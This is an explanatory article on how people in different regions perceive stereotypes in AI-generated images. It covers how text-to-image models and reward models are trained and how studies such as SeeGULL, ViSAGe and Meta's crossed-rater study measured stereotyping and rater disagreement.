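# Regional differences in how people perceive stereotypes in AI-generated images

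## Image generators, raters and rewards

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer one. When a prompt names a nationality, a profession or some other group of people, the picture often stereotypes that group, for example by showing a Mexican man in a sombrero or a Finnish street under snow. A stereotype is a widely held, generalised belief that links a group with an attribute, and it may be flattering or insulting. A visual stereotype is one whose attribute can appear in a picture, such as wearing a sombrero but not being polite. The depicted group is the nationality, profession or other group that the user wants the image to show.

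The usual objection to stereotyped images is that they do representational harm. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) take the term from Shelby and colleagues, who use it for the ways a system portrays a community or fails to portray it, including stereotypes, demeaning depictions and erasure. Allocative harm, by contrast, occurs when a system deprives people of a job, a welfare benefit or another resource. People in different countries disagree about which images do representational harm, and this matters in practice because developers use people's judgements of images to train image generators.

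### How a model learns to draw

Training starts with pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) describes a pool of more than 10 billion image-text pairs, from which the developers drew about 250 million. Most of the work before training is cleaning the data. For *Lens* (2026), the developers removed broken files, sexual content, watermarked and blurry images, near-duplicates, and images that scored below 3 on an automatic measure of beauty, which left about 800 million images. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes another filter, which discards pairs whose caption does not match the picture. Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, but gives no proportions.

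In the most common design, called diffusion, the software adds random noise to a training picture. A neural network receives the noisy picture and its caption, then estimates the noise that was added. The software compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for all the training pictures. To generate a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Some other systems build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, but they also learn from pictures paired with text.

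Training pushes the network towards images that resemble those that accompanied similar words, and no step measures whether the images are fair. If most web photographs with a country's name in the caption show festival dress, the network is likely to produce festival dress for that country, even if few people there wear it to work.

### What a short prompt leaves open

The prompt "a person from Finland" doesn't specify age, sex, clothing or weather, so the model has to choose them to produce a picture. Its default choices vary by product. For prompts such as "a person" and "someone", *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image overwhelmingly drew women. Neither default matches the world's population, which is about half women.

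Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, measured how often image generators' defaults follow a stereotype and how hard they are to override. They wrote each scene in three versions. One left the attribute open ("a mover helping with relocation"), one named the stereotypical attribute (a man), and one named its opposite (a woman). Across 1,831 scenes, when the prompt left the attribute open, the open-weight model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. The 52% does not apply to prompts in general, because the team kept only scenes where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, about four in ten of the candidates. In scenes where all three sample images for the open version had shown the stereotype, asking for the stereotype worked 97% of the time and asking for the opposite worked 54% of the time. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man in every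 sample for "a woman mover".

A model can follow a prompt perfectly and still fill in the details it leaves open with stereotypes. GPT Image 2 matched the wording of the open prompts in 99.6% of its images, but it had the highest stereotype score of the four models compared.

Some of the extra detail is added before the image model runs, because many commercial systems first use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, usually without showing the result. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 280 everyday prompts such as "a living room" to three of these systems, with and without a country attached, and read the rewritten versions. Naming Mexico added sombreros, mariachi and cactus, naming Egypt added pyramids, and naming Finland added snow and pine even to prompts about advertising or politics. Prompts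 that named the United States stayed closest to those that named no country.

The team then gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian pictures only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. The main test covered only four English-speaking contexts, but within them it shows that a stereotype can come from the rewriter, the image model, or both.

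### Stereotyped output in a 2026 study of face editing

The same tendency appears when commercial products edit an existing face. For *Physiognomy Revisited*, a study for the 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh gave 1,002 AI-made faces to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They made eight requests for each face, combining "Hispanic", "Black", "White" or "Asian" with "gay" or "straight". The instructions ruled out extra people, flags and symbols because the models had sometimes added a romantic partner or a rainbow pin in a pilot. Gemini carried out more than 99% of the requests, while GPT refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the collection of faces. Yet both products consistently declined to answer when shown a face and asked whether the person was gay.

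To test whether the edits differed systematically, Datta and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones. Without a systematic difference, accuracy would be near 50%, as it was (50 to 53%) when the classifiers had to separate two halves of the same group. Between the two groups, accuracy was 83 to 88%, and cropping out the background barely changed it. Accuracy fell to 72% in a subset of GPT's images with neutral expressions, so facial expression explains part of the difference but leaves much of it unexplained. The products also generated short character sketches from the edited faces, with no information about the edit. Jobs in fashion and theatre appeared more often for the "gay" edits, and soccer more often for the "straight" ones. The main runs date from December 2025 and early January 2026, and informal repeats as late as 31 August 2026 found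 the same pattern of compliance and refusal.

High classifier accuracy shows only that the edited pictures look consistently different. Accuracy reached 99.8% for Hispanic against White edits, but those requests called for a visible change. The result for sexual orientation matters more, because there is no correct "gay look" for an edit to reproduce, and the sketches matched familiar stereotypes. The team deliberately used no human raters, to avoid asking people to guess sexual orientation from faces. Classifier results cannot show whether people would call the pictures stereotypical, or which people would. KhudaBukhsh adds in *AI models alter faces* that the origin of these visual stereotypes remains unclear.

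### How human ratings enter

A rater is a person whom researchers or developers pay or ask to judge generated images. The most familiar use of ratings is to evaluate image generators. On the public website Arena, visitors see two images made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking. Researchers who study stereotypes ask narrower questions. Dai and colleagues had twelve people score images from 0 to 5 for how strongly each showed a given stereotype. Company safety tests often measure other things. The tests OpenAI published for ChatGPT Images 2.5 count images that break its rules on matters such as sexual content, hate and violence, but have no category for stereotyping.

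Ratings are also used to filter images. Automatic measures of beauty, like the one behind the Lens collection, are typically trained on people's scores of other pictures, so people's taste can determine which images a model is trained on. The same kind of scorer can pick the best of several finished images before the user sees any.

Raters influence a generator most directly through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score images, including new ones that no person has rated. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how three common reward models were made in *Bias at the End of the Score*. PickScore was trained on choices from a web app where anonymous users typed prompts and picked the image they liked best. For ImageReward, raters graded each image on its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images overall. For HPS, raters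 ranked groups of images and put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt.

That number can then serve as a reward signal, a score that an image model is trained to increase. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes and used it to tune FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weights image model. For each prompt, the model generated 24 images, the software scored them, and training shifted the model toward images like the high scorers and away from those like the low scorers. When the reward came from votes alone, the score kept rising while the actual quality levelled off and then fell. The team therefore added automatic checks, such as whether the image contained everything in the prompt, and combined the results into one score per image. The tuned model gained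 69 points on Arena's rating scale.

Ban and colleagues removed non-English prompts and under-specified one-line prompts from that recipe's tuning set because poor prompts made training unstable. The model therefore got little direct training on short, vague prompts, which leave the most room for stereotypes.

Optimising image generation for a quality score can also change the apparent race of the people shown. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from images of people of different races, paired them with prompts that did not mention race ("a photo of a doctor"), and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward. With HPS as the reward, a classifier labelled as White 89% of the images it had originally labelled non-White. With ImageReward, the figure was 76%. The cause could be the raters, the pictures they had to choose between, or the model underneath the scorer, and the experiment does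 not separate these.

### Who rates, and how far raters agree

An in-region rater lives in the region that the image depicts, and an out-of-region rater lives elsewhere. For a picture of a Nigerian wedding, a Nigerian in Lagos is an in-region rater and a Canadian in Toronto is an out-of-region rater. Kiden and colleagues held workshops with people from many countries, which led to the conclusion that members of a culture must be the ones to evaluate pictures of it. Testing that view requires measuring how much raters differ.

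The standard tool is an agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. For example, if two raters each label five of ten images "stereotypical" and the other five "not stereotypical", they would agree on five images on average by labelling at random in those proportions. If they actually agree on eight, that is three more than chance out of a possible five more, so the coefficient is 3/5, or 0.6.

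If each rater instead flags just one image, and they flag different ones, they still agree on eight of the ten, so the raw percentage is again 80%. But both say "not stereotypical" so often that chance alone would produce agreement on 8.2, and the coefficient is (8 − 8.2)/(10 − 8.2), or about −0.1. Published coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha adjust for chance in this same way, but differ in how they calculate it.

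### Four questions about one picture

A low agreement coefficient doesn't show what the raters disagreed about. For example, the prompt "a man from Mexico" might produce a picture of a man in a sombrero, asleep against a cactus. Studies often ask raters for a single judgment of such a picture, but a rater might be answering any of four questions.

Nationality is generally much harder to see in an image than a sombrero is. In the scenes where Dai and colleagues contrasted two nationalities, automated judges answered "neither" for 86 to 93% of the images from open prompts. A rater who knows the local clothes or shopfronts may notice details that an outsider or a machine misses.

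Whether a rater considers an image a fair likeness can depend on how many images the rater sees. Some Mexican men wear sombreros, so one picture of a Mexican man in a sombrero could be accurate, but a hundred pictures that all contain sombreros would be a poor likeness of Mexico.

Whether an image is *stereotypical* depends on what people commonly believe about the group it shows, so a rater who has never encountered the belief is unlikely to recognise it. Stereotyping also differs from narrowness. Urman and colleagues use "flattening" for reducing a culture to a small vocabulary, and speak of stereotyping only when that vocabulary consists of recognisable clichés.

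*Is it offensive?* An offensive or demeaning depiction insults or degrades the people in it. The picture of the sleeping man recalls an old slur about laziness. A picture of a Swiss family in a chalet is just as stereotypical but may offend nobody in Switzerland. A picture can also offend without any stereotype, for example by showing a sacred garment incorrectly.

Raters may disagree on any of the four questions, whether they live in the same country or on different continents. A reward signal assigns each image a single number, so somebody has to decide which question to base it on and whose answers to count.

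## Detecting national stereotypes in generated images

*ViSAGe* (Visual Stereotypes Around the Globe; Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies to count national stereotypes in generated images on a worldwide scale. It generated portraits of people of 135 nationalities and asked raters which attributes from a list, such as "sombrero" and "poor", they could see in each one. The lists came from an earlier project in which other people had judged which words were stereotypes about each nationality, so the raters never had to say whether an image was stereotypical. The results therefore depend on the judgements of both groups.

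### A list of stereotypes in words

The earlier project, *SeeGULL*, is a collection of stereotypes in English that each pair a nationality with an attribute, such as "Italian, gangsters" or "Nepalese, mountaineers". Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) started from 100 known pairs. Seventy came from a 1951 UNESCO publication on how people in eight Western countries described various nations, and thirty came from StereoSet, a dataset for testing language models. The team showed these pairs, two at a time, to three language models and had the models continue the list. Together with a parallel exercise for US and Indian states, this produced 80,977 different candidates. Many were noise, so the team ranked them by how distinctively each attribute was associated with a country and sent the top 1,000 for each of eight world regions to human raters.

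Three raters who lived in the region judged each pair as stereotypical, not stereotypical or unsure. The instructions asked whether they knew of the belief in society, not whether they shared it. At least one rater recognised a stereotype in 7,750 pairs, but all three did so in only 1,171. For about 85% of the collection, then, only one or two raters recognised a stereotype.

The category "in the region" was also broad. The 89 raters lived in 16 countries, but only three lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, all in Kenya. None lived in Mexico or Bangladesh, so the in-region raters for Mexicans were in Brazil and Colombia, and those for Bangladeshis were in India. Raters in Kenya might not know which stereotypes people in Gambia or Senegal hold about Gambians.

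To see whether location mattered, Jha and colleagues recruited a second panel for seven of the regions, made up of people who identified with a nationality from the region but lived in North America. Three raters again judged each pair. The two panels often disagreed. All three raters in North America recognised "Indian, smell bad" as a stereotype, but none of the three in South Asia did. Two of the three raters in East Asia recognised "Japanese, greedy" as a stereotype, but none in North America did. The team counted a pair as a stereotype if at least two of the three raters recognised it. By that measure, at least 10% of stereotypes were recognised only by the North American panel, and at least another 10% were recognised by both panels.

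Some of this difference could be chance, because each panel has only three raters. If every rater, wherever they live, had an even chance of calling a certain pair a stereotype, two panels would reach different majority verdicts half the time. The comparison also includes only people who live in a region and people with roots there who live abroad. It leaves out North Americans with no connection to the region, who may know different stereotypes.

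### Which stereotypes a picture can show

Many of SeeGULL's attributes, such as "kind" or "talkative", are not visual, so Jha and colleagues filtered the list before they generated any images for ViSAGe. Three raters in the United States, who identified with Asian, European and North American origins, rated how strongly they agreed that each attribute "can be visually depicted in an image". The team kept an attribute only if all three agreed or strongly agreed, which reduced 1,994 attributes to 385.

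Raters strongly agreed that attributes such as "elephant" and "blonde haired" were visual. They agreed less strongly about "rich", "poor" and "snake charmer", because a viewer has to infer these from other things in the picture. They mostly disagreed that "calm" and "professional" were visual. For about 29% of the attributes, no two raters gave the same answer, so whether an attribute is visual is partly a matter of opinion.

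The filter left far more visual attributes for some nationalities than for others. Australians had 63, Mexicans 46 and Indians 34, while about thirty nationalities, including Swiss, Canadians and Ukrainians, had just one. A short list might mean that people hold few visual stereotypes about a country, or that the language models and raters used to build SeeGULL missed some.

### What the raters saw

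The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022. For each nationality, the team generated five images from each of three prompts: "a photo of" a person of that nationality, "a portrait of" such a person, and the nationality followed by "person". This gave 15 images per nationality and 2,025 in total.

Raters saw each image with the visual attributes that SeeGULL links to the nationality, mixed with an equal number of random visual attributes that it does not. The attributes appeared five at a time, along with a "none of the above" option. Raters selected every attribute they could see and drew a box around the part of the image that showed it. The random attributes served as a control, because both kinds of attribute would score highly if raters selected almost anything or if the images were vague enough to fit almost anything. Three raters judged each of the 40,057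 image-attribute pairs, about 20 per image.

Jha and colleagues computed three scores from the selections. The *likelihood* of an attribute for a nationality is k/n, where n is the number of times raters could have selected it and k is the number of times they did. With 15 images and three raters, n is 45.

The *stereotypical tendency* of a nationality's images compares the two kinds of attribute:

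stereotypical tendency = average likelihood of the stereotypical attributes / average likelihood of the random attributes

Suppose an invented nationality has two stereotypical attributes, and raters select one 18 times out of 45 and the other 9 times out of 45. The likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. If raters select two random attributes 6 and 3 times out of 45, those likelihoods average 0.1. The stereotypical tendency is the ratio of the two averages, 0.3/0.1, or 3.

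The third score, for *offensiveness*, uses ratings that came with SeeGULL. For each of the 1,800 most common attributes, three raters considered the sentence "Most [group] are [attribute]" and scored it from −1 (not offensive) through 0 (unsure) and 1 (slightly offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). "Gangsters" averaged 4, "poor" 2.3 and "rich" −1. ViSAGe combines these with the likelihoods:

offensiveness = average likelihood of the stereotypical attributes × average offensiveness rating of the attributes that raters saw in the images

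If the two attributes in the example have offensiveness ratings of 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the nationality scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If people in another region had rated the same two attributes 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5 and the nationality would score 0.15. The first region's ratings make the offensiveness score four times as high as the second's, even though the images and what the raters saw in them are the same.

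### A threefold average

On average, raters were three times as likely to see a stereotypical attribute as a random one. The published scores cover the 105 nationalities with more than one visual attribute. A rough average of those scores gives a likelihood of about 12% for stereotypical attributes and 4% for random ones. So the images leaned towards the stereotypes, but most of the listed stereotypes were absent from most of the images.

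The results for individual nationalities vary enormously, and a high ratio can mean very different things:

| Nationality | Likelihood, stereotypical | Likelihood, random | Stereotypical tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togolese | 0.35 | 0.00 | infinite |
| Thai | 0.01 | 0.00 | infinite |
| Sudanese | 0.38 | 0.01 | 27.4 |
| Nigerian | 0.08 | 0.00 | 27.3 |
| Mexican | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| French | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
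| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The images of Nigerians were 27 times as likely to show a stereotypical attribute as a random one, about the same ratio as for Sudanese people. But raters saw stereotypical attributes nearly five times as often in the Sudanese images. The Nigerian ratio is high because raters selected almost none of the random attributes. For 20 nationalities, including Togolese, Swedes and Thais, they selected so few that the ratio is infinite or undefined. Mexican images have a ratio of only 2.2, although raters saw stereotypical attributes in them more than twice as often as in the Nigerian ones. The first column of numbers, which shows how often raters saw stereotypical attributes, is therefore a better starting point for judging how stereotyped a country's images are than the ratio in the last column.

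The random attributes differ between nationalities, which adds more noise. If they include something common, such as a hair colour, the ratio falls, which may be why 18 nationalities scored below 1. The tables have separate entries for "Nepali", with a ratio of 5.9, and "Nepal", with a ratio of 0.6. The same nationality can apparently look heavily stereotyped or not stereotyped at all, depending on the word used for it and the attributes attached to that word.

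Some of the stereotypical attributes were ordinary descriptions. The ones raters saw most often in images of Sudanese people were "dark", "thin", "skinny" and "underweight". Most Sudanese people have dark skin, so an image that shows it may be accurate. To judge whether the thinness is accurate, one would need to know how common it is in Sudan and how often the model draws it, and ViSAGe measures only the latter.

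*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) proposes a stereotype score equal to the share of generated images that show an attribute minus the share of real people who have it, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if 70% of a model's doctors are men and 60% of real doctors are, the score is 0.1. If only half of the model's doctors are men, the score is 0, because the model under-represents men, contrary to the stereotype. The paper found that newer models, such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, still over-represent stereotypical attributes, and that the problem is worse for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet. The real-world shares come from censuses and online sources, and are much easier to find for the sex of doctors than for beards or turbans. A language model supplies the list of possible stereotypes, so the method still depends on a judgment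 about what counts as one.

ViSAGe also tests automated detection of stereotypes. Jha and colleagues had software write 50 captions for each image and searched the captions for the visual stereotypes on the list. The stereotypes that stood out in the captions also had a high likelihood in the human ratings only about 45% of the time. For Indians, the captions mentioned cows and elephants that were not always in the images. The captioning software may have learned the same stereotypes as the image model, which would make it unreliable for detecting them in the model's output.

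### Which images scored as offensive

Images of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia had higher offensiveness scores than images of people from other regions. Scores were highest for images of Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians, and lowest for images of Australians, Swedes, Danes, Norwegians and Nepalese.

These rankings are less reliable than the threefold average. Raters saw stereotypical attributes in the images of Jordanians only about 2% of the time. Even if all of those attributes had the maximum rating of 4, the score would be about 0.08. The likelihood for Bangladeshis was 0.26, so attributes rated like "poor" would give a score of about 0.6. Jordanians can rank near the top only if most other nationalities score close to or below zero, or if the ranking depends heavily on a normalisation step that Jha and colleagues mention but don't describe.

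Scores can fall below zero because "not offensive" counts as −1. If all the stereotypes about a country are flattering, the more often the model draws them, the less offensive its images appear. Images of Danes and Swedes are rated among the least offensive but could still be quite stereotyped, since raters saw stereotypical attributes in about 10% of cases and almost no random attributes.

Multiplying two averages also ignores whether the higher-rated attributes are the ones that appear more often. In the invented example, the score is 0.6 whether the attribute rated 3 is the one raters saw 18 times or the one they saw 9 times. Weighting each rating by how often its attribute appeared would give 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

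### Stereotypical pull

ViSAGe's second experiment tested how far a model departs from its default portrait when a user asks for something different. Jha and colleagues use the term "stereotypical pull" for a model's tendency to return to a stereotype when the prompt is neutral or asks for something else.

They generated three sets of images for each nationality. The default prompts named only the nationality, the stereotypical prompts added an attribute from that nationality's list ("a poor Bangladeshi person"), and the non-stereotypical prompts added a visual attribute that SeeGULL does not link to the nationality ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They then converted each image to a long list of numbers with CLIP, a neural network that gives similar images similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. They measured the similarity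 between two sets by averaging this value over pairs of images.

For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were more similar to the stereotypical set than to the non-stereotypical one. The similarities were 0.950 and 0.924 respectively for Bangladeshis, and 0.869 and 0.834 for Australians. The exceptions included Japanese, Swedish and Moroccan people. Many of the gaps were small, and the count of 121 does not reflect their size. For North Koreans, for example, the similarities were 0.970 and 0.968.

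The more similar the stereotypical and non-stereotypical sets were, the less difference the added words made. The similarity was 0.910 for Bangladeshis and 0.793 for Australians, and it was generally higher for nationalities from the global South. In the example images, the model drew rich and poor Swiss people quite differently, but a "rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like a poor one. This is a more serious fault than a stereotyped default, because the user asked for something else and did not get it.

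CLIP probably accounts for some of the pattern. Like image generators, it was trained on captioned images, and if few of those images showed Bangladeshis, it may be worse at distinguishing between pictures of them, which could partly explain the high similarities. Nobody in this experiment checked the similarities against human judgement, although the examples suggest that the effect is at least partly visible.

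### Whose judgement the scores contain

The raters of the ViSAGe images did not see the nationality in the prompt. A rater who knows that a portrait is meant to show a Mexican might mistake any wide hat for a sombrero, and hiding the nationality prevents that. But it also means that the raters reported only whether an item such as a sombrero was in the image, not whether the image was a good likeness of a Mexican or stereotyped Mexicans.

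Where a rater comes from hardly matters for identifying a hat, but it does matter for judging whether someone is "poor". A viewer in Dhaka may recognise the clothes in a portrait as normal for an office worker, while a viewer in Chicago may see faded cotton and select "poor". Raters selected "poor" for about half of the Bangladeshi images. Without ratings from people in Bangladesh, there is no way to tell how much of that comes from the images and how much from the raters' idea of poverty.

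The paper is inconsistent about where these raters lived. The main text says they lived in the United States and identified with different nationalities, while the appendix describes the project's annotators as "diverse in region of residence". In either case, Jha and colleagues did not break the results down by where raters lived, so ViSAGe cannot show whether people in different countries perceived the images differently.

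SeeGULL is similarly inconsistent about where the people who rated the offensiveness of words lived. Jha and colleagues recruited them in North America, according to the main text, but they lived in India, according to the appendix. The raters' location could change which countries' images count as the most offensive, as the invented example shows. Individual raters also disagreed a great deal. For "uncivilized", one of the three raters chose "not offensive" and another chose "extremely offensive".

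ViSAGe gives every image in which raters saw an attribute the offensiveness rating of the word for that attribute. However, an image can be more or less offensive than the word. Many people would find the sentence "Most Bangladeshis are poor" insulting but might not be offended by a dignified portrait of a man in worn clothes, and a cruel caricature could offend them much more than the word does. Later studies asked raters directly whether an image was offensive.

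ViSAGe covers 135 nationalities, but the people who judged the stereotypes came from far fewer countries. People in 16 countries helped decide which stereotypes went on the list, with wide gaps in Africa and Latin America. According to the main text, people in just one country decided which of those stereotypes were visual and which appeared in the images. The threefold average is still fairly reliable, because the same raters judged both the stereotypical and the random attributes. The comparisons between countries are less reliable, and the offensiveness ranking is the least reliable. Jha and colleagues say that not every stereotypical attribute is undesirable in an image, and that developers have to decide which ones matter for a particular use.

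### Stereotype lists and newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is now very old for an image model. Jha and colleagues expected their results to hold for other models but did not test any. Researchers have since applied the same lists to newer models, including in *SoS*, a January 2026 study of prompts in different languages. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher took 171 national and cultural identities from SeeGULL and wrote simple prompts for a person, woman or man of each. They hired native speakers to translate the prompts from English into 13 other languages, then ran them on seven models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

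They wanted to know whether an image follows the meaning of the prompt or the language it is in, which they call its surface. When a user asks in Finnish for a picture of a German, the model might draw somebody who looks German or somebody in a Finnish forest. Their score, Surface-over-Semantics, compares the image with two averages:

score = similarity to the average image of the named identity − similarity to the average image from prompts in that language

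A negative score means the language of the prompt had more influence than the identity. Six of the seven models had negative averages, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, which averaged 0.05. The other six leaned strongly towards the prompt's language in at least two languages.

To check the score, Holtermann and colleagues had a German, an Indian and a Chinese rater choose which of five cultures best matched each of 450 images. The majority choice matched the score 74% of the time. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a coefficient of 0.55, and was lower when any of them chose a culture unrelated to the identity or the language. Three people are too few to establish how Germans, Indians and Chinese people in general see such images, but the result shows that even naming the culture in a picture is uncertain.

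The team then used the ViSAGe list to test whether the prompt language influenced images in stereotypical ways. A vision-language model described each image, and a statistical test identified the words distinctive of each combination of language and image model. The team compared those words with the listed visual stereotypes for countries where the language is spoken. Images that FLUX.1 made from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the listed stereotypes about Chinese people, while those made from Finnish prompts covered none of the ones about Finnish people.

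FLUX.1 was measured as stereotyping China heavily and Finland not at all, but flaws in the lists of stereotypes make this comparison unreliable. The Finnish list had only one entry, "sauna", so it could not detect the models' tendency to draw snowy forests. Trees appeared in more than 68% of the images that one of the Stable Diffusion models made from Finnish prompts. The Chinese list, by contrast, is too broad. Its 21 printed terms include "red", "short", "thin", "clear", "blonde" and "brunette", which could match descriptions of all kinds of pictures. The Arabic list covers 15 countries with 14 terms, among them "pyramid", "oil" and "kidnapping". The Japanese list includes "attractive", which ViSAGe itself gives as an example of an attribute that is hard to depict.

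The stereotype lists also missed some disturbing patterns. Nearly a quarter of the images that Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts had "blood" in their descriptions, and the team found people with scars and blood in images from Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts too. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that relying on fixed lists can be limiting, and recommend also looking for whatever is distinctive in a model's output.

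Urman and colleagues used that approach on rewritten prompts, first identifying each country's distinctive words and then considering whether they were stereotypical. Switzerland had only one visual attribute in ViSAGe and so received no stereotypical tendency score, but it was among the most flattened countries in their results. At least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96% of the rewritten prompts for Switzerland and the Nordic countries. The words for Switzerland included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue".

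Open-ended extraction can find stereotypes missing from predefined lists, but it produces only words. A person still has to recognise "chalet" as a cliché about Switzerland and decide whether "birch" is one about Finland. Urman and colleagues made these judgements themselves, using stereotypes documented in earlier research as a reference, and acknowledge that people from those countries may see the same patterns differently.

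## Likeness and stereotype as judged inside and outside a region

Two people can disagree about whether a picture is a fair likeness of a place even if neither is wrong about the facts. Suppose there are three regions. In one, one shop in ten has a thatched roof and the rest have plain concrete fronts. In the other two, only one shop in 200 has a thatched roof.

An outsider has to guess which of three equally likely regions a pictured shop is in. If the shop is thatched, the probability that it is in the first region is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.005 + 0.005), or about 91%. If it is concrete, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.995 + 0.995), or about 31%. The thatched shop therefore looks much more like the first region to the outsider. A resident who compares the pictures with local shops reaches the opposite conclusion, because nine in ten of those shops are concrete and only one in ten is thatched.

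Outsiders judge how well a feature distinguishes the region from other places, while residents judge how common it is there. If an image model puts a thatched roof on every shop it draws for the region, outsiders will recognise the region each time, but residents will see a caricature. In practice their judgments may differ even more, because outsiders can also be wrong about how common thatched roofs are.

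### One set of images, raters in three regions

Hall, Bell and colleagues at Meta AI (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, looked for such differences with a crossed design, in which raters from Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia all judged the same images. They recruited 15 to 25 people in each region. One person from each region judged each item, so every picture of a region had one rater from that region and two from outside it.

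The pictures showed six kinds of object that exist in all three regions: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from GeoDE, a collection of everyday scenes from around the world. Two image models generated the others from prompts that named either the object alone ("car") or the object and a region ("car in Africa").

In one task, raters saw 6,600 pictures one at a time. They said whether the object was there and, if so, ticked every region they felt had similar objects. They then did the same for the background. In the other task, they saw 15,300 sets of a reference picture and two others, and chose which of the two showed the more similar object and which was more appealing.

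With three raters per item, the two tasks add up to 65,700 responses, which fits the published total of over 65,000 annotations. Hall and colleagues then excluded raters who too often failed to recognise objects in the real photographs. This removed about 13% of the responses in the comparison task and 2% in the single-picture task, so the analysis probably uses about 59,000. The remaining raters were 20 people in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, 17 in Britain, Italy, Romania and Spain, and 23 in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand.

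### What insiders and outsiders accepted

For real photographs, in-region raters were more likely than outsiders to say that the object and the background looked like the region. For generated images, the results were mixed. Hall and colleagues graphed these proportions without giving the numbers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

To find out why raters disagreed, the team examined individual pictures. In-region raters often accepted, and outsiders often rejected, images with few regional markers, such as a bag without a distinctive pattern, or a car or dog on a street that could be almost anywhere. Outsiders were more willing than in-region raters to accept rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia, simple cooking pots as Southeast Asian, and saucy pasta or meat and potatoes as European. The European examples show that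 the effect isn't confined to poor regions or to insulting images.

After the ratings were finished, 23 raters (five in Africa, eight in Europe and ten in Southeast Asia) answered a voluntary survey about how they had decided. Respondents in all three regions frequently relied on stereotypes. One in Southeast Asia looked for "classy or elegant" backgrounds when judging whether a place was European, and one in Europe recognised Africa by undeveloped houses and rudimentary tools.

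Some respondents also looked for similar pictures on Google, but image models learn from web pictures too. If most web pictures labelled "Africa" show villages, a rater who compares a generated village with them will find that it matches.

Where raters lived even affected whether they recognised the object. Southeast Asian raters said some of the images generated for "storefront in Southeast Asia" did not show a storefront, while raters elsewhere thought they did. The same happened with cooking pots in Africa. But in-region raters sometimes rejected real photographs of cooking pots taken by people in their own region, which suggests that the definition of a cooking pot also varies within a region.

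Raters in different regions agreed less about which picture was more appealing than about which object was more similar. Agreement on appeal was lowest for images of Europe. Some raters chose a picture for its attractive background rather than its object, especially when the background was stereotyped, as in one model's images of cars. This matters for reward models such as PickScore, because raters can prefer an image for exaggerated scenery that a resident would object to.

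### Why an automatic score favoured stereotypes

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores instead. One of these, Region-CLIPScore, is meant to measure how well an image represents a region. It uses CLIP, the network that ViSAGe used to compare images. CLIP converts both images and text to lists of numbers, and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. Region-CLIPScore is the similarity between an image's list and the list for a region's name.

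Hall and colleagues found that the score could be 2 to 5 points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which tended to be strongly stereotyped, than for generated images of Europe or for real photographs. This difference is large, because a point is apparently 0.01 on the similarity scale, and the team's cut-offs for deciding whether an object is present lie between 0.21 and 0.25.

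The likely cause is the way people write captions. Someone who photographs an ordinary car in Lagos has little reason to put "Africa" in the caption, but someone who photographs a village on safari probably does. A network trained on such captions would associate the word with whatever sets Africa apart, and would score pictures much as the outsider in the thatched-roof example does. One of the two image models was also built on CLIP, so it may have drawn the features that CLIP associates with each region. Hall and colleagues did not test either explanation.

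At the same Region-CLIPScore, in-region raters tended to accept a larger share of real photographs than outsiders did, and the gap was widest for Southeast Asia. Hall and colleagues advise researchers to avoid the score or use it with caution. If a developer used it to filter training pictures or as a reward signal, the image model would probably learn to exaggerate regional markers.

### How far the findings reach

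The images in this study show everyday objects, which the team chose partly to spare raters uncomfortable content. People may react differently to caricatures of themselves than to caricatures of objects they use, such as cooking pots. Both image models are several generations old, so the study can't show how often current models draw rudimentary tools or rural backgrounds. The difference between what residents and outsiders recognise depends less on the model, since it also appeared with real photographs.

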